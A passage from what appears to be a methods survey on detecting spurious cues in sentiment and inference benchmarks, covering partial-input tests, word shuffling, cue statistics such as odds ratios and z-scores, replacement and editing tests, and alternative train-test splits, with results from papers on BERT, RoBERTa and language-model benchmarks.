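| Same design, no pretraining | Full text | 88.2% | 73.7% | 59.1% |
| Same design, no pretraining | Stop words only | 60.0% | 57.3% | 50.5% |

When tested on IMDB reviews reduced to stop words, BERT scored 68.7% if it had trained on stop words and 57.7% if it had trained on full reviews. Training on full reviews apparently left much of the stop-word signal unused, although the lower score may also reflect how unfamiliar bare stop words are to a model trained on normal text.

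Liusie and colleagues also found evidence that stop words do harm on other kinds of text. They ranked the Twitter posts by how "positive" their stop words were according to the IMDB frequencies. This ranking was almost unrelated to the posts' true labels, but the model without pretraining still labeled posts positive more often when their stop words were "positive". It was relying on a correlation from IMDB that no longer helped. BERT did this only slightly. The same pattern appeared when they trained on Yelp and tested on SST, where BERT's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 87.8% and the other model's from 93.0% to 71.4%.

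It isn't clear how much of these falls comes from stop words. Twitter posts differ from film reviews in length, vocabulary and subject, and their labels come from emotions such as joy and anger instead of a verdict on a film. The ranking shows that models rely on stop words and that pretraining weakens this reliance, but not how many points they lose because of it.

### Using one field at a time

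Amazon polarity reviews have a title and a body, so another way to reduce the text is to leave one out. The comparison requires three classifiers of the same type, trained on the same reviews using titles alone, bodies alone or both, and scored on the same test reviews. The title's contribution is the accuracy with both fields minus the accuracy with bodies alone. If the title-only classifier scored 80% and the full one 95%, this would not mean that titles account for 80 of the 95 points, since the body usually expresses the same sentiment.

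A high title-only score is less suspicious here than a high hypothesis-only score in natural language inference, because the title is the buyer's summary and a person could reasonably guess the star rating from it. The body-only score would also show how much two reported figures can differ just because one model read the titles and the other didn't.

*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) uses a similar field-by-field method on language models that act through software tools. It trains a simple word-based classifier on each tool's output separately to find which output reveals the label. Because this doesn't show that the language model uses that information, the paper then replaces the revealing type of text with a placeholder and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. As a control, it also replaces another recurring type of text. Tests on reviews need the same control, because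 deleting any text may slightly lower a model's accuracy.

Swapping titles between held-out reviews tests a model that has trained on both fields, with no retraining. It works best as two separate tests:

- Swap titles between reviews with the same label. Each title still has the right sentiment but now belongs to another product. A fall in accuracy means that the model was using the match between title and body, or that mismatched products confuse it.
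- Swap titles between a positive and a negative review. The test set is balanced, so every review has a partner. These reviews no longer have a correct label, and the useful figure is how often the model's answer agrees with the original label of the title and how often with that of the body.

Swapping all the titles at random would mix same-label and opposite-label swaps, since about half of the new titles would come from the opposite class. The same-label swap is also the control for the opposite-label swap. If a model changes 2% of its answers after a same-label swap and 30% after an opposite-label swap, the title's sentiment probably explains most of the difference.

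Researchers have extended partial-input tests to multiple-choice questions by showing a model the answer choices without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such benchmarks, runs this test with three strong language models and takes a majority vote. Questions that models answered correctly from the choices alone also had much higher accuracy when models saw the question too, but questions flagged as containing a shortcut had slightly lower accuracy. Evidently, a model can succeed on partial input without the question containing a shortcut, so it matters how the model got the answer.

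### Finding out how few words are enough

A test can also vary the size of the vocabulary. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) compares SNLI, the inference dataset written by crowd workers, with versions written by language models. It trains naive Bayes on the hypotheses alone, using only the most informative words. With ten words, the classifier scored more than 60% on every dataset written by a language model, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

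A curve of accuracy against vocabulary size shows how widely a dataset's signal is spread across words. If ten words give most of the score, someone can inspect all ten in a few minutes. If accuracy keeps rising over thousands of words, no single artefact can explain the score. Like the full bag of words, the curve can't show whether the signal is spurious, since the ten most useful words in a review dataset could all be adjectives of praise and blame.

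### Word counts on language-model benchmarks

Newer benchmarks aim to test abilities such as legal or causal reasoning, where word counts should be almost useless. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues tested this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024). They trained logistic regression to predict the correct answer from the single words and word pairs in each question, and also from readability measures.

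The benchmarks have between two and seven possible answers, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is (*P*o − *P*e)/(1 − *P*e), where *P*o is the observed accuracy and *P*e is the accuracy expected from guessing. A kappa of zero means accuracy no better than guessing, and one means perfect accuracy. On Amazon polarity, the 2015 bag-of-words model has a kappa of (0.904 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.81, and the best character network has a kappa of 0.90.

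Kappa was above 0.2, the usual threshold for slight but detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was above 0.6 on two, Corporate Lobbying (a legal task) and SpaceNLI (which tests inferences about where things are). For SpaceNLI, which has three possible answers, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. These results are more worrying than a higher kappa on product reviews, where words such as "excellent" legitimately indicate a good rating. It is hard to think of a word that could legitimately show whether a conclusion about spatial relations follows.

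Pacchiardi and colleagues then looked for signs that language models use these patterns. They divided the test questions into those the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the two groups. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the questions the classifier got right. The evidence is moderate (*p*-values between 0.05 and 0.1 after correction for testing eleven model families). It also shares a weakness with the "Easy" and "Hard" sets for SNLI, since the questions the classifier got right may simply be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and say that only changing the patterns directly could settle whether the models use them.

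*Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses such checks to repair benchmarks in which a model has to tell true answers from false ones, but surface features such as negation, hedging and length reveal which answers are true. It removes items until a classifier using only these features does little better than guessing. The classifier scored 52.2% on the resulting 476-item version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

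Applying the same treatment to Amazon polarity, by removing reviews until word counts no longer predict the label, would damage the dataset. Most of the words that predict a star rating are legitimate evidence of it, unlike hedging and length as predictors of truth. The remaining reviews would be mainly sarcastic, mixed or mislabeled.

### Shuffling the words

A bag-of-words model is a different model from the one whose score needs explaining. Shuffling the text removes only the word order, so the original model itself can be tested.

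*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on sentences with shuffled words. One of the tasks was SST-2, which labels single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers kept only sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, so accuracy started at 100%. They then put the words in random order, leaving the final punctuation in place, and tested the classifiers without retraining them. They averaged the results over ten shuffles and three models.

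The classifiers still labeled 84.0% of the shuffled sentences correctly. The figure rose to 88.4% when Pham and colleagues kept pairs of neighboring words together, and to 90.6% when they kept groups of three together. When they swapped only two nouns, the classifiers labeled 97.8% of the sentences correctly.

These figures look higher than ordinary accuracies because they leave out the sentences that a classifier got wrong before shuffling. RoBERTa labeled 94.5% of the SST-2 development set correctly and kept 84.3% of its correct answers after shuffling. It would therefore label roughly 80% of all the shuffled sentences correctly, and perhaps slightly more if shuffling corrected some of its mistakes.

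To compare tasks, Pham and colleagues calculated a sensitivity score, (100 − *p*)/(100 − *b*), where *p* is the accuracy after shuffling and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. The score is zero if word order makes no difference and one if accuracy falls to chance. It is (100 − 84.04)/50 = 0.32 for SST-2 and 0.99 for CoLA, a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The comparison with CoLA is not quite fair, because a scrambled sentence really is ungrammatical. The classifiers were usually right to change their answer and lost points only because the scrambled sentences kept their original labels.

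Individual sentiment words seem to explain why RoBERTa can often still classify SST-2 sentences correctly after their words are shuffled. Pham and colleagues took the sentences that RoBERTa labeled correctly in all five shuffles, about 65% of the development set, and estimated which word mattered most to each prediction. About 57% of these words were in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the most important word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time.

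They conclude that a single word can predict at least 60% of the labels in the development set. That estimate seems to assume that words missing from the dictionary work the same way, since only about 37% of the set met both conditions. The method also needs the full classifier to pick out the important word. Still, the finding supports a benign reading of the shuffling result, because words such as "thrilling" are genuine cues.

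Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped. Its accuracy on shuffled SST-2 sentences then fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, but its average accuracy on normal sentences stayed about the same, at 94.2% compared with 94.5%. On the four other tasks they tried, average accuracy rose at least slightly. Making the model more sensitive to word order did not improve its sentiment classification, which is further evidence that the task rarely requires word order.

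### Why retraining changes the result

When shuffling the test text lowers accuracy, the model may have lost information it needs, or it may perform badly because the text is unlike anything it was trained on. Shuffling the training text helps to separate these causes.

| Where the words are in random order | Test text | What the accuracy indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts only | Shuffled | How far this model's answers depend on order, including the effect of unfamiliar input |
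| Training and test texts | Shuffled | How well the words predict the label without their order |
| Training texts only | Normal | Whether a model that learns the task without order can handle ordinary text |
| Pretraining texts only | Normal | Whether the model needed normal word order before it learned the task |

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied the last two cases in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its place. They then trained it on SST-2 in normal word order, and it scored 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for the same model with normal pretraining. When they also shuffled the SST-2 training sentences and tested on normal ones, models could still score above 80%.

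The gap between these two results suggests that a model can learn most of the word order it needs for sentiment from the labeled examples. Experiments described as "trained on shuffled text" can therefore have quite different outcomes, so a report should state which texts had their words shuffled.

Sinha and colleagues also pretrained a version of RoBERTa that received no information about word positions. It scored 83.2% on SST-2, and a network with no pretraining scored 82.0%, so the version without positions gained almost nothing from its pretraining. Its score is therefore better evidence that the training method failed than that a model can't score higher using word counts alone.

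SST-2 contains single sentences, while the average review in Amazon polarity has 91 words. A longer review usually contains more sentiment words, which should make shuffling less harmful. But it can also contain a sentence about a rival product or an earlier model, and shuffling would mix those words with the reviewer's opinion of the product. The SST-2 figures therefore can't replace a test on Amazon polarity. Such a test should shuffle the title and body separately to preserve the boundary between them, and should include the reviews the model got wrong before shuffling.

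### Shuffled text and large language models

Large language models can classify reviews without any training on the task, which removes one of the choices in the table but adds complications. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) asked two open models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral 8x7B, whether film reviews were positive. On 1,583 reviews in normal order, the models were right 91% and 93% of the time, respectively. Schmaltz then shuffled the reviews, kept the labels, and tested methods for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. On the shuffled reviews, most existing methods accepted too many wrong answers with high confidence.

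Schmaltz points out that shuffling is also a control for contamination, since the models are unlikely to have seen long passages of the shuffled reviews. This makes a fall in accuracy harder to interpret, because the model may have lost either the word order or the ability to recognise reviews from its pretraining data.

Large models are sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly different models represent the same sentences internally. On its scale, similarity was 0.47 for normal sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase and 0.22 when one received scrambled words. The effect was small in the first layer and grew in deeper ones. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), two older multilingual models could fill in 44% and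 33% of missing words in normal sentences, and almost none in fully scrambled ones. If shuffling leaves such models' sentiment predictions unchanged, the reason lies in the task, since the models do not ignore word order in general.

A strong model may also work out roughly what a scrambled text meant. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave recent models written reasoning about competition mathematics problems, with the words in random order, and asked for the final answer. The models were right 62% to 90% of the time, but almost never when random words replaced the original ones. The shuffled reasoning may still have contained the answer as a number, so the models didn't necessarily reconstruct any of the argument. Still, a large model's high score on shuffled reviews could come from the words alone or from partly recovering the original meaning. Logistic regression on word counts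 cannot restore the order, so it is the safer measure of how much the words alone reveal.

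## Listing candidate cues and deciding which are spurious

The words with the largest weights in a word-count classifier affect its predictions most, so they serve as a list of candidate cues. Someone still has to decide which of these words express an opinion. Other regularities, such as a review's length or the phrase "3 out of 10", don't appear as single words, but findings from other datasets suggest which of them are worth counting.

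### Cues that researchers have found

A cue is natural if it was already in the data and injected if experimenters added it. Experiments with an injected cue can show that a model is able to learn that kind of pattern, but only a natural cue shows that the benchmark itself contains such a pattern.

The names in the table below come from Wang and Culotta. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, 2021) found the product and genre words by looking for words that are important to BERT's predictions but express no sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava measured negation, length, punctuation and identity terms in data that include CivilComments (online comments labeled as toxic or not) and RewardBench2 (answers to prompts marked as preferred or rejected). The source marker is the message header from *Why Should I Trust You?*,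 and Zhou, Tang and colleagues (*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, 2024) injected the writing styles.

| Cue | Dataset | Evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Film-review sentences | A classifier gave "spielberg" a large positive weight and "seagal" a large negative one | Natural |
| Product and brand words | Amazon kitchen reviews | "Utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" were among the words most important to BERT | Natural |
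| Genre and subject words | SST-2, Yelp | "Sitcom" in film reviews, "burgers" and "donuts" in restaurant reviews | Natural |
| Stated ratings | IMDB | At least 12% of reviews contain one | Natural |
| Negation | MultiNLI | Negation in the hypothesis nearly triples the odds of contradiction | Natural |
| Length | MultiNLI | Hypotheses over 1.5 times as long as the premise are more often neutral | Natural |
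| Length and punctuation | RewardBench2 | In one subset, answers with over 300 words or over five colons are more often rejected | Natural |
| Writing style | Yelp, five star ratings | BERT learned an added link between formal writing and high ratings | Injected |
| Source marker | Online discussion groups | 99% of the posts with the word "Posting" were in the atheism group | Natural |
| Identity terms | CivilComments | Editing out racial and ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 48 points | Natural |

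The kitchen reviews are the most similar to Amazon polarity, and Chew and colleagues detected spurious words in Amazon polarity itself. The evidence on length, punctuation and news source markers comes from other tasks, so it only suggests what to count in reviews. An agency name such as "Reuters" could be a cue in AG News if that agency supplied mostly business stories, and counting agency names by category would show whether it is one.

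Stated ratings, such as "3 out of 10", are the best-documented cue in long film reviews. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports that they are about equally common in positive and negative IMDB reviews and in the training and test sets. They are easy to miss in a list of single words, because "3" occurs in both classes and only the whole expression indicates the label.

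There is also evidence that models use these ratings. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a method for finding small edits that reverse a classifier's output. Among the 902 reviews that needed the smallest edits, edits that made the output positive tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones, and edits that made it negative tended to do the opposite. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) treats the ratings as a known artefact and uses them to test detection methods.

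Stated ratings can add little to IMDB accuracy. If a classifier that ignored them got 10% of the reviews containing them wrong, reading them perfectly would correct at most 10% of that 12% of the dataset, or 1.2% of all reviews. It is also debatable whether stated ratings are spurious. The IMDB and Amazon labels come from the writers' own ratings, so "4/10" expresses the label more directly than any adjective. It is a genuine cue for predicting a rating, but a correct prediction based on it is no evidence of how well the classifier understands the rest of the review.

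### What injected cues can show

Zhou and colleagues sort cues into three classes: occurrence, style and concept. Occurrence covers a particular word, a set of synonyms or a category of words, such as country names. Style covers how formal the writing is and which author it resembles. Concept covers the subjects a text discusses and the opinions it expresses about them.

To add an occurrence cue to the version of the Yelp data with ratings from 1 to 5 stars, they first removed "honestly" from all the reviews. They then added it to 25% of the 2-star reviews, 50% of the 3-star reviews, 75% of the 4-star reviews and all of the 5-star reviews, leaving the 1-star reviews without it. One test set followed the same pattern and another reversed it, so that "honestly" was most common in 1-star reviews. For the style cues, they had a language model rewrite the reviews. For the concept cues, they joined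 reviews of a beer's palate to reviews of its aroma or appearance, and BERT had to rate the palate.

| Class | Injected cue | BERT's accuracy, same pattern | BERT's accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Occurrence | Any of 15 phrases similar to "honestly" | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Occurrence | A country name instead of a city name | 65.0% | 38.1% |
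| Style | Formal instead of casual writing | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Style | Shakespeare's style instead of Hemingway's | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Concept | Comments on aroma instead of appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept | An opinion of the aroma that matches the palate rating | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The test countries and cities did not appear in training, so BERT had learned something about the two categories, not just a list of names. Searching for spurious words one at a time could therefore miss a cue spread thinly over many names.

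These drops overstate how much each cue added to accuracy, because reversing a cue both removes its help and makes it misleading. The cues are also much stronger than most natural ones. Larger models were often less affected, but not always, so they should be checked too. For "honestly", the macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights classes equally) fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.72 to 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

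The last row has a close parallel in product reviews. A review may discuss a novel's plot, binding and delivery, and opinions on all three may be correlated in the training data. A model could then do well on the benchmark without identifying which opinion determined the rating.

### Measuring the strength of a cue

The conditional label rate is the share of texts containing a given cue that have a given label. In a balanced sample of IMDB reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found at least one of the words "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" in 17.9% of the positive reviews. Of all the reviews with at least one of these words, 82% were positive. For every 1,000 reviews of each class, 179 positive reviews and about 40 negative ones therefore contained at least one of the words.

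The odds ratio divides the odds of a positive label in texts with the cue by the odds in texts without it. The odds are 179/40 = 4.5 with one of the words and 821/960 = 0.86 without, so the odds ratio is about 5.2. A ratio of one means no association. Changing the class balance changes the conditional rate, but if texts are sampled at random within each class, the odds ratio stays the same apart from chance. The odds ratio is therefore better for comparing Amazon polarity with the unbalanced source reviews.

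Neither number takes account of luck. A word that occurs once always has a conditional rate of 100% for one of the labels. The z-score measures how far the observed rate *p* is from the rate *p*₀ expected if the word had no connection with the label, relative to the usual random variation among *n* texts:

z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Suppose a word occurs in 100,000 Amazon polarity training reviews, of which 51% are positive. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100,000) = 0.00158, so z = 0.01/0.00158 ≈ 6.3. Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a billion tries, but the odds ratio is only 1.04. A classifier that labeled all of these reviews positive would get 51,000 right instead of the 50,000 expected from guessing, which adds 0.03 points to its accuracy on the 3.6 million training reviews.

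Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI and corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the cutoff at a z of about 5. With two balanced classes, a word that appears in 100 reviews passes if 75% of them are positive, while a word that appears in a million reviews passes at 50.25%. In a dataset as large as Amazon polarity, almost every common word will be significant, so we have to use effect size to decide which words deserve attention.

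Effect size has two parts, the strength of the association and the number of reviews it covers. The table shows four invented words in the Amazon polarity training set.

| Reviews with the word | Share positive | z-score | Odds ratio | Extra correct answers compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 26.8 | 4.0 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 51% | 6.3 | 1.04 | 1,000 |
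| 200,000 | 80% | 268 | 4.3 | 60,000 |

The last column, *n*(*p* − 0.5), is the most useful for ranking candidates when the concern is an inflated score, although it doesn't account for what a classifier already gets right using other words. The odds ratio is more useful for finding cues that could badly mislead a model about a small group of reviews.

The z-score also assumes that the reviews are independent, which is doubtful for names. If the 2,000 reviews in the second row all mention one director and concern ten films, they may mostly reflect which of those ten films people liked. In the extreme case where all the reviews of each film agree, the effective sample size is ten and z falls from 26.8 to 1.9. Amazon polarity has no product numbers, so this dependence is hard to correct for. Counting a word only once per review at least prevents repetition within a review from increasing *n*.

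Small correlations can still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues fed single words, one at a time, to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 points higher for the high-scoring group, which included ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". The same comparison on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, gave a difference of only 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the experiment doesn't show how much these words matter in a full sentence.

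### What "spurious" means

If "excellent" and "Spielberg" occur with positive reviews equally often, their statistics are the same. Whether either word is spurious depends on the definition of "spurious".

Gardner and colleagues count any word that carries information about the label as spurious, which includes both words. They have a point about "excellent", since 18% of the IMDB reviews with "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" are negative, and a reader who judged by that word alone would often be wrong. But meeting their standard would mean discarding nearly four fifths of the positive reviews with these words, to leave equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The remaining reviews could be a good test of how models handle negation and sarcasm, but they would no longer resemble what people write about films.

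Only "Spielberg" is spurious by Eisenstein's replacement test; "excellent" is not. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name would leave the sentiment the same, while replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" would usually reverse it. Eisenstein describes the sentiment of a film review as invariant to the actors' identities but not independent of them, because some actors appear in better films.

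Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show how rarely words are uninformative. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". Balancing the subjects across the two labels stops "pizza" from predicting praise, but adjectives still predict the label. If one sentence in ten uses negation, a sentence with "great" is positive 90% of the time, even with no mistakes in data collection. Negations and adjectives would both be uninformative only if exactly half of the sentences with each label used negation. Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations to bias in how people write and collect examples, which seems too narrow, since ordinary language produces them without such bias.

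Balancing single words would not remove every misleading pattern either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each text again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

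Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some of the correlations that others want to remove. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and revise them if the context contradicts them. Similarly, it could be sensible to guess that an otherwise uninformative review of a Spielberg film is positive. Counting such guesses toward i.i.d. accuracy is appropriate if the classifier will only ever see reviews from the same site and period. They become a problem when someone uses the score as evidence that the classifier can identify the opinion in a review, or expects the same score on reviews of Spielberg's next film.

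A word list for Amazon polarity needs a stated purpose. Eisenstein's replacement test is the most practical way to make the list, because a person can apply it to a few hundred words without knowing how the model works.

### Comparing similar sentences

Wang and Culotta tried to automate the replacement test. For each sentence containing a given word, they searched the dataset for a sentence that lacked the word but had a similar context, using BERT to compare the five words on either side. They matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. They also matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive.

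A word's estimated effect is the average difference between the label of each sentence containing it and the label of that sentence's match, with positive counted as 1 and negative as −1. If a word occurs in four positive sentences and three of their matches are negative, its estimated effect is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5. If only one match is negative, the effect is 0.5.

This average was not enough to separate the two kinds of words, since some spurious and genuine words had similar values. Wang and Culotta therefore combined it with other measurements, especially how closely the contexts matched, and trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine. They trained it on a few hundred hand-labeled words. Two annotators agreed on 96% of them.

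| Dataset | Words labeled spurious | Words labeled genuine | AUC, same dataset | AUC, trained on a related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 90 | 174 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Amazon Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

AUC is the probability that the word classifier gives a randomly chosen spurious word a higher spuriousness score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the Kindle reviews, the classifier's AUC is 0.66, which means it ranks about one pair in three incorrectly. That is too unreliable to replace a human reader, especially when labeling 219 words takes so little time.

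The human labels may be the more important finding for Amazon polarity. More than half of the labeled words with large weights in the Kindle classifier were spurious, including "boy", "girl" and "mother". However, the Kindle data had only 20,232 sentences, and some of these words occurred about 20 times. Chance correlations this strong should be much rarer among millions of reviews, though correlations caused by real differences between products would remain.

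Wang and Culotta then removed the suspected words from the sentiment classifier. They tested it on a minority group, where the spurious words pointed to the wrong label, and a majority group, where those words pointed to the right one. AUC on the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews, but fell by about 20 points on the majority group. The combined result got worse because the majority group was larger, so the words had been raising the classifier's overall score. The size of that rise doesn't carry over to an ordinary test set, because Wang and Culotta built both groups from sentences with strongly weighted words.

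### Comparing datasets

Wang and colleagues don't use hand-labeled words until the final check. They first rank words by their attention scores in BERT, weighted by the model's confidence in its classification. Attention scores control how much each word contributes to the network's next layer. They then compare the ranking with one from another dataset, assuming that "terrible" matters in reviews of anything while "Spielberg" matters only for films. Finally, they replace each remaining word with similar words. If accuracy changes a lot, they treat the original word as spurious.

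This last step helps with words such as "delicious", which is a genuine cue but rarely occurs outside food reviews. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed BERT's output from negative to positive, although the complaint about moldy bread was the same.

After each step, annotators judged whether each of the 50 highest-ranked words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of words they considered spurious.

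| Dataset | After ranking by attention | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators behind the kitchen result judged only whether a word expressed sentiment, so they would have marked "utensils" as spurious even if it had no correlation with the label. A high attention score is also weak evidence that a word changes the output. When Wang and colleagues hid the confirmed spurious words from the trained model, its accuracy on kitchen reviews containing them went from 99.15% to 99.21%, so these words seem to have added almost nothing to its accuracy.

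Hiding these cues during training and testing raised accuracy slightly on other data, from 98.2% to 98.6% on Amazon electronics reviews and from 71.5% to 72.8% on the film reviews in SST-2. The small gains suggest that most of the drop in accuracy from kitchen reviews to film reviews has other causes.

Comparing datasets can also miss a spurious cue they share. Kitchen and electronics reviews both come from Amazon, so words about late parcels or refunds could be important in both and therefore look genuine. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar objection. Comparing against reviews from a site that doesn't sell products would be more useful for finding cues that come from Amazon.

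### Editing a cue out

Ravuru and Srivastava test more directly whether a model uses a cue. Their procedure, UNMASK, has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short computer programs, such as one that checks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
2. The programs run on 5,000 labeled texts. A pattern survives if it has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant association with a label, both in the main sample and in a part held back for confirmation. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
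3. A screening test looks at texts where the pattern points to the wrong label. The classifier must give that wrong label more often than it gives the same label to texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a text without changing the correct label. It may not simply substitute a synonym. A second language model checks the label without knowing what it should be.
5. The pattern counts as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

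A model may use a pattern even if the pattern fails the last step. On MultiNLI, the one pattern that neither BERT nor RoBERTa appeared to use had only 27 usable pairs of original and edited texts. Its average effect was a fall of 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for ordinary negation, which passed. The test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the models may well use that pattern too.

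For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure with BERT on SST-2 and IMDB. All the selected patterns were sentiment words or evaluative phrases.

| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns selected | 10 | 10 |
| Mean odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Patterns with enough examples to test | 5 | 8 |
| Mean change in BERT's probability after editing | −0.26 points | −0.67 points |
| Patterns found to be used | 0 | 0 |

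None of the changes was significant, even at the looser 0.05 level. One phrase pattern on SST-2, which includes "not enough" and "too much", has an odds ratio of 14.5 but covers less than 1% of negative sentences. Without it, the mean for SST-2 would be 3.9. An IMDB pattern meant to find "favorite" near a negation matches the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including inside words such as "know", so in effect it tests for "favorite" alone.

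Ravuru and Srivastava had expected to find nothing, because sentiment words express what the label measures. But they also describe the words as correlations that "models have learned to ignore", which the experiment doesn't support. The edits kept the sentiment, so a model that used "excellent" as one sign among many would still predict "positive".

Measuring the change in probability makes such use even harder to see. Suppose that logistic regression gives a long review a score of 6, including 1.6 from the word "great". Removing the word lowers the score to 4.4 and the probability from 99.8% to 98.8%. The classifier used "great", but the probability falls by only one percentage point, which is below the 3-point threshold. Measuring the change in the score would avoid this problem.

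Other results from the same paper suggest that BERT does use information connected with these words. All eight IMDB patterns passed the screening test, so BERT made more errors in the direction of the sentiment words, though this could also happen because reviews that mix praise and criticism are harder. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight patterns, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This crude intervention probably also removed much of the model's general information about sentiment, but the drop is hard to explain if BERT ignores the words.

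Edits that preserve the label can sometimes reveal reliance on genuine cues. "Idiot" and "stupid" are relevant to whether a comment is toxic. When GPT-4o removed such insults while keeping the comments toxic, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by about 67 points. GPT-4o often removed several patterns together, so the insults may not account for the whole fall, but BERT evidently had trouble recognising toxicity expressed in different words. There was no similar fall on SST-2, where sentences average only 19 tokens (words or parts of words). This is some evidence that BERT can recognise sentiment without the particular words removed. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so the remaining text could easily compensate for a missing word.

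The sentiment result also may not apply to other models, because it comes from a single training run of BERT, while the other two tasks had two models and three runs each. The tested patterns did not include names, product words or stated ratings, which are the more plausible spurious cues in reviews.

Those cues are easier to test, because an editor can replace "Spielberg" with another director or "Cuisinart" with another brand and be fairly sure that the sentiment stays the same. Testing a sentiment word requires reviews in which it doesn't express the writer's opinion. For example, a negative review of a poorly printed *Great Expectations* contains "great" only in the title. Replacing the title with *Bleak House* throughout should leave the rating unchanged, so a large change in the model's score would show that it was responding to the title's words. Editors can also reverse a review's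 sentiment while leaving the names and products alone.

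## Re-dealing examples between training and test sets

Editing a cue out of a text tests one cue at a time, and someone has to identify the cue first. Moving whole reviews between the training and test sets leaves every text unchanged and can disable many related cues at once. For example, if all the reviews of a novel are on the same side of the split, a model that has learned to associate the heroine's name with one-star reviews gains nothing from it at test time, and nobody has to list such names in advance. Which cues stop helping depends on which reviews the split keeps together.

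| How to divide the reviews | What stops helping at test time |
|---|---|
| At random, several times | Nothing, but the spread of scores shows how much one draw matters |
| Each product on one side | Titles, characters, model numbers and known faults |
| Each writer on one side | A writer's favorite phrases and rating habits |
| Earlier reviews for training, later ones for testing | Wording and products that were popular only for a time |
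| Short reviews for training, long ones for testing | Cues found mainly in short reviews |
| Clusters of similar reviews on one side | Subjects and wording that similar reviews share, including near copies |

### Random re-splits

A published benchmark normally has one fixed split into training and test sets. If developers keep comparing models on it, a model can score highest because it happens to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, looked for this effect in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers, each with the best reported accuracy of its time on the same sections of the *Wall Street Journal*, and got six of them to run.

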